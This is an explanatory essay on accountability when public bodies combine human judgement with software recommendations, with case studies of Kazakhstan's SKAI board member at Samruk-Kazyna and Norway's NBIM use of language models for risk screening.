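# Accountability when public bodies mix human judgement and machine recommendations in allocating money and services

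## What accountability means when people and software decide together

Public bodies decide who receives money, investment, a contract or a service. Officials once made these allocation decisions from their own reading of a file. Many now work with software that gives them a recommendation, which may be a score, a ranking, a warning flag or a draft answer. A mixed decision is one in which both the recommendation and human judgement shape the result. Welfare offices, grant agencies and sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that a state owns) all make such decisions. People disagree about whether software may take part in them at all, and about who answers for the result when nobody can tell which part came from the machine.

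In an invented case, a sovereign wealth fund owns shares in a mining company. Every night a program that the fund licenses from a supplier scans news and company filings and gives each holding a risk score from 0 to 100. The fund's risk staff have set it to flag anything above 70. The mining company scores 73 because of reports of forced labour at one of its sites. An analyst reads the program's summary and agrees with the flag, and a portfolio manager sells the shares. Two months later it emerges that the reports concerned another company with a similar name. By then the shares have risen by a fifth.

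Several people and bodies had a part in the decision to sell. The manager gave the order on the analyst's advice. The analyst would not have looked at the company that morning without the flag, and the software would not have raised it if the risk staff had set the threshold at 75. The board had approved a policy of selling over forced labour, and the supplier wrote the code that confused the two names. Giving each of them a percentage of the responsibility does not help. The sale needed both the flag and the analyst's agreement, for example, so the whole outcome depends on each contribution and the shares add up to far more than 100%. It is easy to name the deciding body, meaning the person, board or agency with the legal power to decide. Here it is the fund's management, but naming it only identifies who had the power to sell.

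### Accountability and its neighbours

The most useful definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements have to be present. A fund that publishes a list of its sales is transparent, but it is accountable for them only if a particular body can question the list and act on the answer. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them, and they need not be penalties. Many ombudsmen, for example, obtain redress without any power to punish.

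This definition is narrower than everyday usage. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for praising or criticising officials, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can call them to account. A conscientious analyst has the virtue, but others can question her about the mining shares only if the mechanism exists. Accountability in this narrower sense is also retrospective. Setting the threshold at 70 is a form of control, and accountability begins when someone has to explain that choice.

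In this definition, an actor is a person or an organisation. A program can print reasons for its score, but a fine or a dismissal has no effect on it, so a forum has to look for the people and organisations behind the program. In that search, it can easily confuse four different things.

An action or error only needs to have changed the outcome to count as a cause, so the program's mistake and the analyst's agreement both caused the sale. The duty to answer for an outcome comes with a position, so the fund's chief executive has to explain the sale to the board even if she was on leave that week. Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. An analyst with four minutes for each flag deserves less blame than one who had all afternoon and never opened the news story. Liability is a legal duty, set by statutes and contracts, to pay, repair or accept punishment. It can fall on an organisation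 in which nobody behaved badly, and it does not cover everything for which people can deserve blame.

Policies pass through many committees and officials, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, and it existed in public administration long before risk scores. Forums can still assign responsibility in several ways. A court can hold the organisation itself to account. A parliament can summon the person at the top, who takes the blame for everyone below. A forum can also, in theory, make any one member answer for the whole body, although this seems fair only in small bodies such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each official on their own contribution.

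Only the last approach requires the forum to know who did what. If the human and machine contributions can't be separated, a forum can still make the fund or its chief executive answer for the mining shares. But it can no longer match blame to conduct, and punishing people for their rank or membership often looks unjust. Philosophers use the term responsibility gap for cases in which harm occurs and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. Software also adds new candidates for accountability. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute over whether accountability should rest with the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

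### How far software enters a decision

How much any of these people could have done differently depends on what the software was used for. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that designers can automate into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The scheme is still in use; *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) restates it and notes that the level of automation can differ between functions. Most disputes about allocation decisions arise over the selection, which people and software can share in several ways.

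| What the software does | Example in a state fund | What the human still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | Collects news and filings on each holding | The whole judgement, and what else to read |
| Screens out options | Drops companies from a list before anyone reads it | The choice among the companies that remain |
| Proposes an answer | Marks a holding "sell" and gives reasons | Whether to accept, reject or look further |
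| Sets a default | Sells on Friday unless someone objects | Whether to step in before the deadline |
| Votes | Casts one vote on an investment committee | The other votes, and the rules for counting them |
| Decides under supervision | Trades alone within fixed limits | The limits, the spot checks and the power to switch it off |

The same advice can have very different effects as a proposal and as a default. If the analyst is ill for a week, the fund keeps its shares under a proposal but sells them under a default. An override, a human decision that departs from the recommendation, takes no effort under a proposal, but under a default someone has to notice the deadline in time. Screening is less visible than either, since the people who choose from the remaining list may never learn what it removed. A vote is the rarest arrangement, and it became a practical question with SKAI, the AI system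 that has a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund.

In some agencies, computers already routinely make decisions under human supervision. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in 2014 the computer decided 77% of applications for child benefit in the Netherlands. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a case as possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the necessary facts. Agency staff therefore controlled the rules for sorting cases and handled the cases those rules sent to them.

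The order of the table is rough. A single machine vote on a board of nine is lower in the table than a default that nobody has time to check, but it leaves people more control. Many systems also fit several rows at once, as the invented program does when it gathers news, leaves everything under 70 unflagged and proposes a sale. In human-factors engineering, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that scales of automation predict much about how people and highly automated systems perform together. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* also reports the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that a great deal of automation can coexist with a great deal of human control. Rystrøm and colleagues object that the labels are too broad, since a system that "suggests" may produce a single number or several paragraphs of text, which an official would check in quite different ways. A forum can use the row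 to decide what to ask about, but to judge how much control a person really had, it also needs to know how much time, information and authority that person had.

### Why nobody can separate the shares

Even a forum that knew all of this about the mining shares could not divide the sale into a human part and a machine part, partly because software influences what people look at. In the Netherlands, according to Zouridis and colleagues, the computer decides about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. A set of fraud-risk rules selects the rest, roughly 1.1 million, for officials to handle. An official may examine one of these returns with great care and complete independence, but sees it only because a rule selected it.

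Summaries have a similar effect inside a single file. One participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a care assessment. The summary contained something completely different from the assessment. She noticed because she read it, and the participant thought the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. This is one second-hand account and not evidence of how often such errors happen, but it shows how hard it would have been afterwards to separate her part in the decision from the software's. If she had missed the error, the wrong plan would have carried her name and reflected her professional judgement, based on false information about the client.

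People also adapt to automation, which, as Parasuraman and colleagues warned, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Zouridis and colleagues recount that Dutch officials who entered forms into early decision systems could still manipulate the information to get the result they wanted. Such a decision is formally the computer's, though the official produced it. The opposite habit is automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite contrary evidence. An analyst who has seen two hundred sound flags will probably read the next one less suspiciously. Her agreement then reflects both her own judgement and the program's record, and no later inquiry can measure how much each contributed.

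Some of the people who shape a decision make their choices before the case exists. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) follows the Dutch student grant system from paper files to software. When files were on paper, officials had enormous discretion. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. From the mid-1960s computers took over more and more of the work, and the department had to standardise each step it automated. Discretion moved to the people who design the systems. Zouridis and colleagues call these designers the new street-level bureaucrats, the usual name for officials who deal with citizens face to face, although the designers never see an individual case.

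A designer can decide a case without meaning to. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may shut out women who took maternity leave. The rule is fully understandable and uses no machine learning. Its author may never have thought about maternity leave, and the official who applies it may have no power to depart from it. The older arrangement also had gaps in accountability. Zouridis and colleagues note that until the end of the 1980s the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs and lacked extensive audit systems. The student whose grant depended on her sewing therefore had few places to complain.

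In the invented case, an ordinary record of the trade would show the date, the price, the words "forced labour" and the names of the analyst and the manager. Nobody could tell from this record whether the analyst would have sold without the flag. To have evidence of that, the fund would have needed to record her opinion before she saw the score, and to keep the score, the threshold, the version of the program and the summary on her screen. A fund can choose to keep all this, but it has to decide beforehand. Even a perfect log cannot establish what she would have done in different circumstances.

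### The chain of roles in a state fund

Because the duty to answer for a decision can come with a position, a fund can assign that duty without settling each person's share of responsibility. The closest thing sovereign wealth funds have to a common rulebook is the Santiago Principles, a set of 24 that the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds drafted in 2008. Members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) adopt them voluntarily, and local law takes precedence over them, according to IFSWF's *Santiago Principles* page.

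Principle 6 calls for a clear division of roles. Under Principle 7, the owner, in practice the government, sets the fund's objectives, appoints the governing body and oversees operations. Under Principle 8, the governing body, often a board, sets the strategy and is ultimately responsible for the fund's performance. Principle 9 leaves individual investment decisions to management, and the working group's commentary says governments should stay out of them. Principle 13 covers professional and ethical standards for staff. Principle 14 calls for clear rules for dealing with third parties, and Principle 18.2 calls for the fund to state how far it uses external investment managers, what authority they have, and how it selects and monitors them.

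Accountability runs back up the same chain under Principle 10. Management answers to the governing body, the governing body to the owner, and the owner to the legislature or the public. If the fund is a pool of assets with no separate legal identity, as in Norway, its manager answers directly to the owner.

If a member of parliament asks about the mining shares, the minister can properly reply that ministers do not pick investments. The board can explain its policy on forced labour, which Principle 19.1 obliges the fund to disclose because it is not a financial ground for selling. Only management can explain the sale itself. The answers become more general further up the chain, partly by design, because the working group wanted to keep politicians away from single trades. The analyst can have a role to answer for, and perhaps some blame, without any liability. She would probably pay nothing,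 because the commentary on Principle 13 favours legal protection for board members, managers and staff, such as indemnity and insurance, to encourage them to act in good faith.

The software supplier's accountability is the least clearly defined in this chain. None of the 24 principles mentions software that recommends or decides. When a fund hires an external investment manager, the commentary describes a written agreement that covers the mandate, the expected performance and the risk. A firm that licenses scoring software manages no money, so it falls under the general rule on third parties, even if its scores lead to more sales than any outside manager orders. Funds could close this gap in their own contracts without changing the Principles, but Global SWF's *Call for Action* (2023) called for a comprehensive reformulation, arguing that the world and the industry had changed greatly since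 2008. The urgency depends on how much funds rely on such tools, and there is little evidence on that. In an IFSWF survey described in Chief Investment Officer's *SWFs Lag in Using AI for Compliance, per IFSWF Survey*, 15% of respondents used AI-enhanced tools in compliance, which is only a small part of a fund's work.

### A public of millions and an applicant with a name

A benefits agency owes a decision to a particular person. In the Netherlands, Bovens and Zouridis explain, that person can lodge an objection, a procedure that the General Administrative Law Act makes mandatory. They can then go to an administrative court, and do not need a lawyer to do so. The court reviews how the official used discretion in that case. This process contains every element of accountability, and the person with the most to lose can start it.

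Automation can weaken this protection even where the right of appeal stays intact. Dutch child benefit changes when a child turns 6 or 12, and Zouridis and colleagues found that parents did not receive the underlying decision unless they asked for it, which makes it difficult to object to. The detailed rules that automation requires also leave judges less discretion. Agencies also share data. The tax authority's figure for a citizen's income goes into a national database, and other bodies use it for their own means-tested schemes, so the agency that refuses a benefit may be several steps away from the one that made the mistake.

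A state fund has no applicants. It owes its duty to the public as a whole, and under Principle 19 that duty is mainly to earn the best return for the risk it takes. If the mistaken sale cost 50 million dollars in a country of 5 million people, each person lost ten dollars and has little reason to go to court. The mining company has a grievance, but it never applied to the fund, so it would ordinarily have no decision to appeal. That leaves the board, the ministry, the auditors and the legislature, who mostly see annual results for the whole portfolio. An auditor could ask for the flag, the threshold and the analyst's notes, but with no applicant to complain, the auditor would need some other reason to pick that sale out of thousands.

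## Kazakhstan: an AI system with a seat and a vote on a sovereign wealth fund's board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, mostly owns operating companies. It controls the national railway, the electricity grid, the oil and gas company KazMunayGas and the uranium producer Kazatomprom. Its revenue equalled 14% of the country's GDP in 2021, according to an OECD figure that Smolina (2026) cites in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. The government is the only shareholder, and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs the board of directors. The board decides on large purchases and sales of companies, borrowing, and the terms on which the fund offers shares to investors. In September 2025 the government gave a voting seat on the board to a computer program called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence).

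### How SKAI reached the board

The government elected SKAI on 26 September 2025, and the fund then presented it to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), called SKAI a "digital independent member" of the board and promised more transparency and better-informed decisions. Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive at the time, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". The government's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), on the Prime Minister's website, gave another reason: SKAI's accurate and independent analysis would significantly reduce the influence of human factors.

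These are reasons to give directors better analysis, but they do not explain why the program needed a vote. Directors could read SKAI's work and vote themselves, as they do with a consultant's report.

SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, which is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a large body of writing. The fund loaded it with all board documents since 2008, along with laws and internal rules. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in which the fund holds a majority stake. The fund's managing director for digitalisation said in a January 2026 briefing, reported by BAQ.KZ in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, that SKAI has no connection to the open internet and that the language model belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. A closed system lowers the risk that confidential board papers leak, but it also means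 that outsiders can test SKAI only with the fund's cooperation.

According to the government, the fund "uploaded" the board papers and SKAI was "trained" accordingly. Those words can describe different processes, and which one was used affects how anyone can later examine a vote. If the program searches the archive each time and gives the relevant documents to the language model, an auditor can ask for the list of documents it found. If engineers instead used the archive to adjust the model itself, no such list exists, because each document's influence is spread across the whole model.

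SKAI relies mainly on what earlier boards did, and others have judged those boards harshly. In November 2025, two months after the election, Kazakhstan's Supreme Audit Chamber found weak strategic planning at the fund, poor control over its development plan and low returns on some investment projects, according to Vedomosti's *Почему в Казахстане задержали руководителей суверенного фонда и железной дороги* (2026). Board papers record what the directors approved and managers' arguments for it, but they may contain much less about how the projects turned out. A program that learns from these papers could easily treat an optimistic schedule as normal, though nobody has published a test of whether SKAI does.

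The word "independent" raises a separate difficulty. Part of a board's job is to supervise management, and independent directors are there because they owe nothing to the people they supervise. SKAI came from the fund, runs on a computer belonging to a company the fund controls, and uses a model owned by a ministry. The fund's 2025 sustainability report, in the part titled Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, says that directors must declare conflicts of interest when they take office and regularly afterwards, and that they do not vote on matters where they have a conflict. If the board discussed new money for Kazakhtelecom, a human director with similar ties to the company would presumably have to declare them, whereas someone else would have to declare SKAI's.

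### Six meetings and almost no dissent

Bektenov chaired the first board meeting with SKAI in October 2025. The meeting covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. SKAI reported that the group's purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge, 75% more than in the same period of 2024, and forecast that the fund would far exceed its plan for the year, partly because of a deal for locomotives. The meeting ended with instructions to management, including one to increase support for domestic producers further.

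The percentage is correct, since the figure for 2024 was 411 billion. The contract figures in the government's account are odder. The group signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in nine months of 2025, but supposedly signed only 414 contracts with 516 producers in the same months of 2024. That would mean the group had fewer contracts than suppliers in 2024, and that the number of contracts rose seventeenfold in a year. The cause may be a typing error in the press release, a change in how the fund counts contracts, or a mistake in SKAI's output. A reader cannot tell whether a person or the program was responsible. The directors asked about the efficiency of projects, but the published account mentions no question about the contracts.

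The chapter "Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors and its Committees" in the fund's annual report for 2025 includes an attendance table that lists SKAI beside the human members. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. Bektenov attended all 21 meetings of the year, and Luca Sutera, an independent director, attended 19. A note under the table gives "objective reasons" for members' absences but doesn't explain why SKAI missed a meeting. There may have been a technical failure, or somebody may have decided not to involve SKAI that day, which would have meant deciding who could vote.

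The same table shows that the board sometimes holds meetings in quick succession. Yerbolat Dossayev, an official from the president's office, joined on 20 December 2025 and had missed three meetings by the end of the year. At least three of SKAI's seven meetings therefore fell within the last twelve days of December. Directors meeting this often have little time to study a program's reasoning, especially if they also have other jobs.

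At the January briefing, the digitalisation director said that each meeting deals with three to seven items. SKAI gives an opinion on each one and bases its vote on that opinion. Over six meetings, this comes to between 18 and 42 votes. He said that SKAI, like the other members, voted in favour on nearly all of them.

Such a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of how much influence SKAI has. Proposals often reach a board after officials have settled the disagreements, so a sensible program and a useless one that always votes yes would produce almost the same record. The human directors may also have followed SKAI's opinions, or SKAI may have repeated the habits of a board that has approved most things since 2008. If SKAI did not vote in favour of a few items, as "nearly all" suggests, the minutes of those items would be more useful evidence, because they would show whether the human directors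 discussed its objection or simply outvoted it.

When all the human members vote the same way, one more vote cannot change the outcome, so any effect SKAI has had so far is more likely to have come from its opinions. Philosophers disagree about whether casting a vote that cannot change the outcome frees the voter from responsibility. If the directors read SKAI's opinion before they vote, it works like a proposed answer, and they may drift towards it even if SKAI has no vote. The opinion can hardly influence them if they see it only when the votes come in, and the published description of the procedure does not specify the order.

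### Whether a program can be a director

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's Law on Joint Stock Companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to sit on a board, and forbids members to delegate their functions. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), an article for investors, Yersain Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, asks whether anybody could challenge the board's decisions because the government elected SKAI to it. He formally leaves aside whether the election was lawful, but he has to work through most of that argument to answer his question.

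The fund relies on a different statute, the Law on the National Welfare Fund of 2012, which applies only to Samruk-Kazyna and its group. Under Article 8(1), the board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. The fund reads this provision as governing the composition of its board in place of the general rule. The government is the sole shareholder, it elected SKAI, and Article 8 does not require a member to be human.

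Ospanov objects that, under Article 2(3) of the same law, the companies law continues to apply to the fund unless the special law provides otherwise. Article 8 settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible, so it does not remove the companies law's requirement that directors be natural persons. He adds that if leaving this requirement out of Article 8 were enough to remove it, the government could also elect a company as a director. The Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial law, permits this, but Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not.

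This is the stronger reading, and the fund's publications support it. According to the sustainability report, the criteria for selecting the fund's directors, including the independent ones, follow the Law on Joint Stock Companies. If so, the fund takes its eligibility rules for human directors from the general law but does not apply those rules to SKAI.

In November 2025 the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) asked the Prosecutor General to examine the appointment. It questioned whether a government resolution can give a program the rights of a person. If it cannot, QAMS argued, a court could annul every decision in which SKAI took part, and the uncertainty would deter investors in the fund's companies. Profit.kz's *К «Самрук-Казына» возникли вопросы из-за ИИ в составе правления* describes the complaint. QAMS also wrote to the Agency for Regulation and Development of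 the Financial Market and to the fund, which replied with the argument from Article 8.

QAMS published the regulator's answer on 15 January 2026, and TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes the main passages. The regulator wrote that only a natural person can be a director and that this rule is mandatory for all joint stock companies, whoever owns them and whether or not the state participates. This rejects an exception for state funds, although the quoted passages do not mention Article 8 by name. The regulator also noted that the fund's corporate governance code has no provisions on the use of AI. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility, including the duty to put the company's interests before their own.

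The regulator's letter is strong evidence of what the law requires, but it has less force as enforcement, because a reply to a shareholder association does not remove a director or cancel a vote. The regulator states the rule in the quoted passages, and QAMS itself concluded from them that its fears about SKAI were fully confirmed. TASS mentions the request to the Prosecutor General, but no answer from that office.

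Kazakhstan's general law on artificial intelligence came into force in the same month. A law of this kind can impose duties on those who own or operate AI systems and determine who pays when a system causes damage. But a clear rule on liability would not make SKAI a natural person, so the problem with Article 54 would remain even if SKAI's owner could compensate investors for its mistakes.

### Who signs the ballot

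In 2025 the board held five meetings in person and 16 by absentee voting, in which members submit ballots by a deadline without discussing the matter together. In 2019, only four of its ten meetings were absentee. SKAI took part in six meetings in 2025, one more than the board held in person, so at least one of the six must have been an absentee vote, and somebody or something must have submitted SKAI's ballot.

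Ospanov asked in December 2025 how this would work and who would sign. A program can output a vote, but it cannot sign a document as the law expects a director to. If an employee of the fund signs the ballot, that person must at least check that it matches SKAI's output, and could in theory alter or withhold it. The employee would then have some of a board member's power without having been elected by the shareholder. An electronic signature would raise the same issue, because a person would have to set it up and decide when SKAI could use it. Ospanov points out that people also upload the documents and configure SKAI's participation in meetings. Depending on the circumstances, a court could regard all this as delegation, which Article 54(1) prohibits.

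A second complication is that, under Article 58(4) of the companies law, an absentee decision is valid only if the ballots that arrive in time form a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. Suppose the quorum is half the members and the board has eight, including SKAI. Three people and SKAI return their ballots before the deadline. If SKAI counts as a member, four of eight ballots have arrived, which is enough. If it doesn't, only three of seven have arrived, and the decision fails even if every ballot was in favour. This would rarely happen, because in practice most of the human directors take part in most votes, but the secretary counting the ballots still needs to know whether to include SKAI.

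The effect on a transaction would depend on how a court treated the defect. Suppose the fund sells a foreign investor a 12% stake in one of its companies, a kind of decision that Article 8 reserves for the board, and the board approves the sale by eight votes to none. If a court simply disregarded SKAI's vote, the count would be seven to none and the sale would stand. A court could also decide that a board with an ineligible member was not a lawful board, or that SKAI's opinion had improperly influenced the discussion. The approval would then be invalid, and the investor would need other legal protection to keep the stake. QAMS warned of this second outcome. The near-unanimous votes reported so far make the first more plausible, but no court has ruled on either.

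Few people could bring such a case. Under Article 58, as Ospanov explains it, a director can challenge a decision that breached the procedures if he voted against it or did not take part. A shareholder can challenge a decision that broke the law or the charter and harmed the rights or interests of the shareholder or the company. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI, and the directors almost always vote in favour. Minority shareholders in the companies below the fund own no shares in the fund itself, so they cannot use Article 58 to challenge its board's decisions. This may be why QAMS went to the prosecutor and the regulator.

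This risk can last for years, because governments and managers change and a later government may not want to defend its predecessor's deals. Ospanov therefore advises investors who do business with the group to consider asking for written assurances that they will be compensated, including for lost profit, if a procedural defect connected with SKAI invalidates a decision. He suggests that buyers of the group's securities could seek formal confirmation from the authorities and the fund that decisions made with SKAI's participation are lawful. If the fund promises compensation and a deal later collapses over such a defect, the public, which owns the fund, will pay even though SKAI's vote probably made no difference.

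### Independent member, member, pilot

Official descriptions of SKAI's position have changed since its election. The fund's September 2025 notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) presented it as an independent director, according to Ospanov, and the launch announcement called it an independent member. The fund's annual and sustainability reports for 2025 list it only as a "member", while the human independent directors keep their title. The sustainability report counts eight members, and the four it counts as independent are all human. When a presidential aide joined in April 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) stated that the board "consists of eight people", which is correct only if the count includes SKAI.

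In June 2026 a third version appeared in the draft prospectus for a share offering by the national railway company, which the fund owns. A prospectus describes a company and its risks to future investors, and lawyers usually check every word. The chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* lists the prime minister, the head of the fund's management and four independent directors. It then adds SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis", intended to improve transparency and the quality of decisions.

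The label "independent" matters because the fund's audit committee, which oversees risk, internal control and the auditors, consists only of independent directors. SKAI could qualify for a place on it only if it counted as independent. That would also raise the number of independent directors to five out of eight, or 62.5%, slightly more than the "up to 60%" that the fund's governance code recommends. The change to "member" avoids these problems and answers part of the regulator's letter, although the fund may have had other reasons for it. The change does not address Article 54, which applies to every member. The word "pilot" doesn't either, unless a special rule permits the experiment, and the passage in the prospectus cites no such rule.

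Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed SKAI in a copy from 27 August 2026, more than seven months after the regulator's letter. The copy predates the replacement of the fund's chief executive that autumn, so it does not show whether SKAI kept its seat afterwards.

### An observer in Abu Dhabi and a minister in Albania

Other institutions have given software a formal role while avoiding some of these difficulties. International Holding Company, a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, created the position of AI observer on its board for Aiden Insight, a program that the technology company G42 developed. According to Ospanov, Aiden follows the directors' discussion as it happens, identifies the main themes and offers analysis and recommendations. Because an observer has no vote, nobody has to sign a ballot for it or ask whether it counts towards the quorum, and only the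 directors decide. This removes the legal problem but leaves open how much the program influences decisions, since the directors may still give its recommendations a great deal of weight.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further than Kazakhstan, at least in the choice of title. In September 2025 he presented a virtual assistant called Diella as a minister for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and operating Diella. This gives parliament and the public a particular person to question, but it does not determine what happens if Diella favours the wrong bidder, or whether an official who followed its advice would share the blame.

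The fund's launch announcement named nobody to answer for SKAI's vote. The government elected SKAI, the fund built it and supplies its documents, Kazakhtelecom runs the computers, and a ministry owns the model. Each could truthfully tell an auditor that another had controlled the part that went wrong. The prime minister is the most obvious person to answer, because he chairs the board and heads the government that owns the fund, but that would be equally true if SKAI did not exist.

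### The arrests of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the anti-corruption service of Kazakhstan's National Security Committee detained Zhakupov, the chief executive who had introduced SKAI, along with the head of the national railway company, Yelzhas Otynshiyev, and others. The committee suspects them of a corruption offence but withheld the details under the law on criminal procedure, as Interfax reported in *В Астане задержаны главы госфонда "Самрук-Казына" и КТЖ* (2026). Three days later a court ordered both men held before trial. Neither had been convicted when Origo's *Letartóztatták két óriásvállalat vezetőjét* (2026) described the case. The authorities also detained senior managers of Kazatomprom, according to Forbes.kz's *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* (2026).

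These are allegations, and none of these reports connects SKAI with them. The arrests are also not a fair test of the promise to reduce human influence, because the investigators have not said when the alleged offence took place or whether it involved a board decision. A bribe is unlikely to appear in board papers, so a program that reads them could work perfectly and still miss it.

After the arrests, the state looked to the fund's executives to answer for the fund. On 18 November Bektenov promised a new chief executive and stronger oversight, and on 1 December the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, to the post. Tokayev told the government to assess the performance of the fund's managers and the heads of its companies by 31 March 2027, and he demanded that their pay and bonuses reflect results, as Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of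 Samruk Kazyna*. The government could also remove SKAI from the board, but this would correct a fault without holding anyone to account for it.

The assessment, as Kemelova describes it, covers the managers but not the fund's own board of directors. Zakon.kz's *Изначальные цели создания "Самрук-Қазына" не были достигнуты* (2026) quotes Tokayev as saying that seats on the boards of the portfolio companies had become paid positions with little work. The Santiago Principles have a fund's board answer to its owner, but Bektenov both chairs the fund's board and leads the government to which it is accountable. Questions about one of the board's votes, whether a person or a program cast it, would therefore have to come from the president, the auditors or parliament. Parliament has been weak in this respect. Tokayev recalled that about fifteen years earlier the fund's leadership had resisted outside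 scrutiny so fiercely that a law banned deputies from asking even harmless questions about the fund, supposedly to protect its credit rating.

### Beyond the board

SKAI's seat on the board is a small part of the fund's plans for AI. *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, on the Prime Minister's website, describes the plans Zhakupov presented at a government session. The fund now uses the name SKAI for a group of tools. One of them gives immediate access to the production and financial figures of four large companies, and the fund intended to connect the rest during 2026. It was also introducing AI assistants in seven areas, including investments, procurement, finance and human resources. Zhakupov said that within two years AI would be involved in 70% of management decisions.

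"Participation" could cover very different uses of AI. A manager who asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract has involved AI in the decision, and so has one who accepts the assistant's choice of supplier without reading the bids. If both count towards the target, readers can learn little from it about who makes the decisions. The target may also encourage managers to consult the software where it adds nothing, since the plan rewards its use. For 2026, every company in the group also had to raise its operating earnings by 5% through AI.

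Procurement is the most sensitive of the seven areas. Tokayev complained on 1 December that the fund writes its own purchasing rules, makes the purchases and checks whether it has followed the rules, which he called a clear conflict of interest. Deals between companies within the group account for 57% of the purchases it makes without competition. An AI assistant that the fund configures and supervises would give it another tool in a process it already checks itself, unless an outside body can inspect the assistant's recommendations.

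Zhakupov's plans may outlast his time in office. At the same meeting, Tokayev urged the fund to lead in the use of advanced technology and warned that AI should not become a toy, according to Qazinform's *Kazakh President orders Government to review Samruk-Kazyna management by March 2027*. If the plans go ahead, software will play a part in many decisions that the board never sees. The secretary records who voted and how at a board meeting, but a purchasing officer who accepts a software assistant's recommendation may leave no such record.

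## Norway: AI as analyst, screener and possible future decision-maker

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has no program with a seat or a vote like SKAI's. Its employees make the investment decisions, but language models now select and summarise much of what they read. The fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad and is worth more than 2 trillion dollars. It is run by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), a part of the central bank. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) reports that NBIM's roughly 700 employees, including lawyers and IT staff, oversee investments in about 7,000 companies in 60 countries.

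### Screening, meetings and trades

Most of the fund's purchases follow an index, the list of companies it uses as a benchmark. When a company joins the index, NBIM usually buys its shares, though staff assess newcomers beforehand and can decide not to buy. In 2025 the fund added a check after purchase, according to NBIM's responsible investment report for that year. Language models screen every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. They scan public information beyond what commercial data suppliers cover, and where a risk appears they search further and write a summary. Within 24 hours of the purchase, the models alert staff if the company may have links to, for example, forced labour, corruption or fraud.

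By then the fund already owns the shares, so the human check comes before a sale, not before the purchase. NBIM says, "We always review the information before we make an investment or risk decision." It does not say how long a review takes, whether the reviewer reads the original sources or only the summary, or whether a second person has to agree. NBIM also says that in several cases it sold before the wider market reacted to the risk, but it does not say how many.

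A related system, nicknamed the "bad apples project", covers the whole portfolio. Oscar Hjelde, an engineer at NBIM, described it at a conference in Singapore. It scans suppliers' data, news, government filings and local media in several languages, and passes possible risks to human analysts, who investigate them. The team that monitors environmental, social and governance risks has regularly used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, since November 2024, according to a CNBC report cited by the Israeli newspaper Globes.

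Another tool drafts agendas for meetings with company executives, using investment papers, notes of earlier meetings and recent news. Portfolio managers hold about 3,200 of these meetings a year and typically spend three hours preparing for each. The draft agenda can affect decisions about the company. If it leaves out a fatal accident at a factory, the manager may not ask about it, and the software then uses the notes of that meeting to draft the next agenda.

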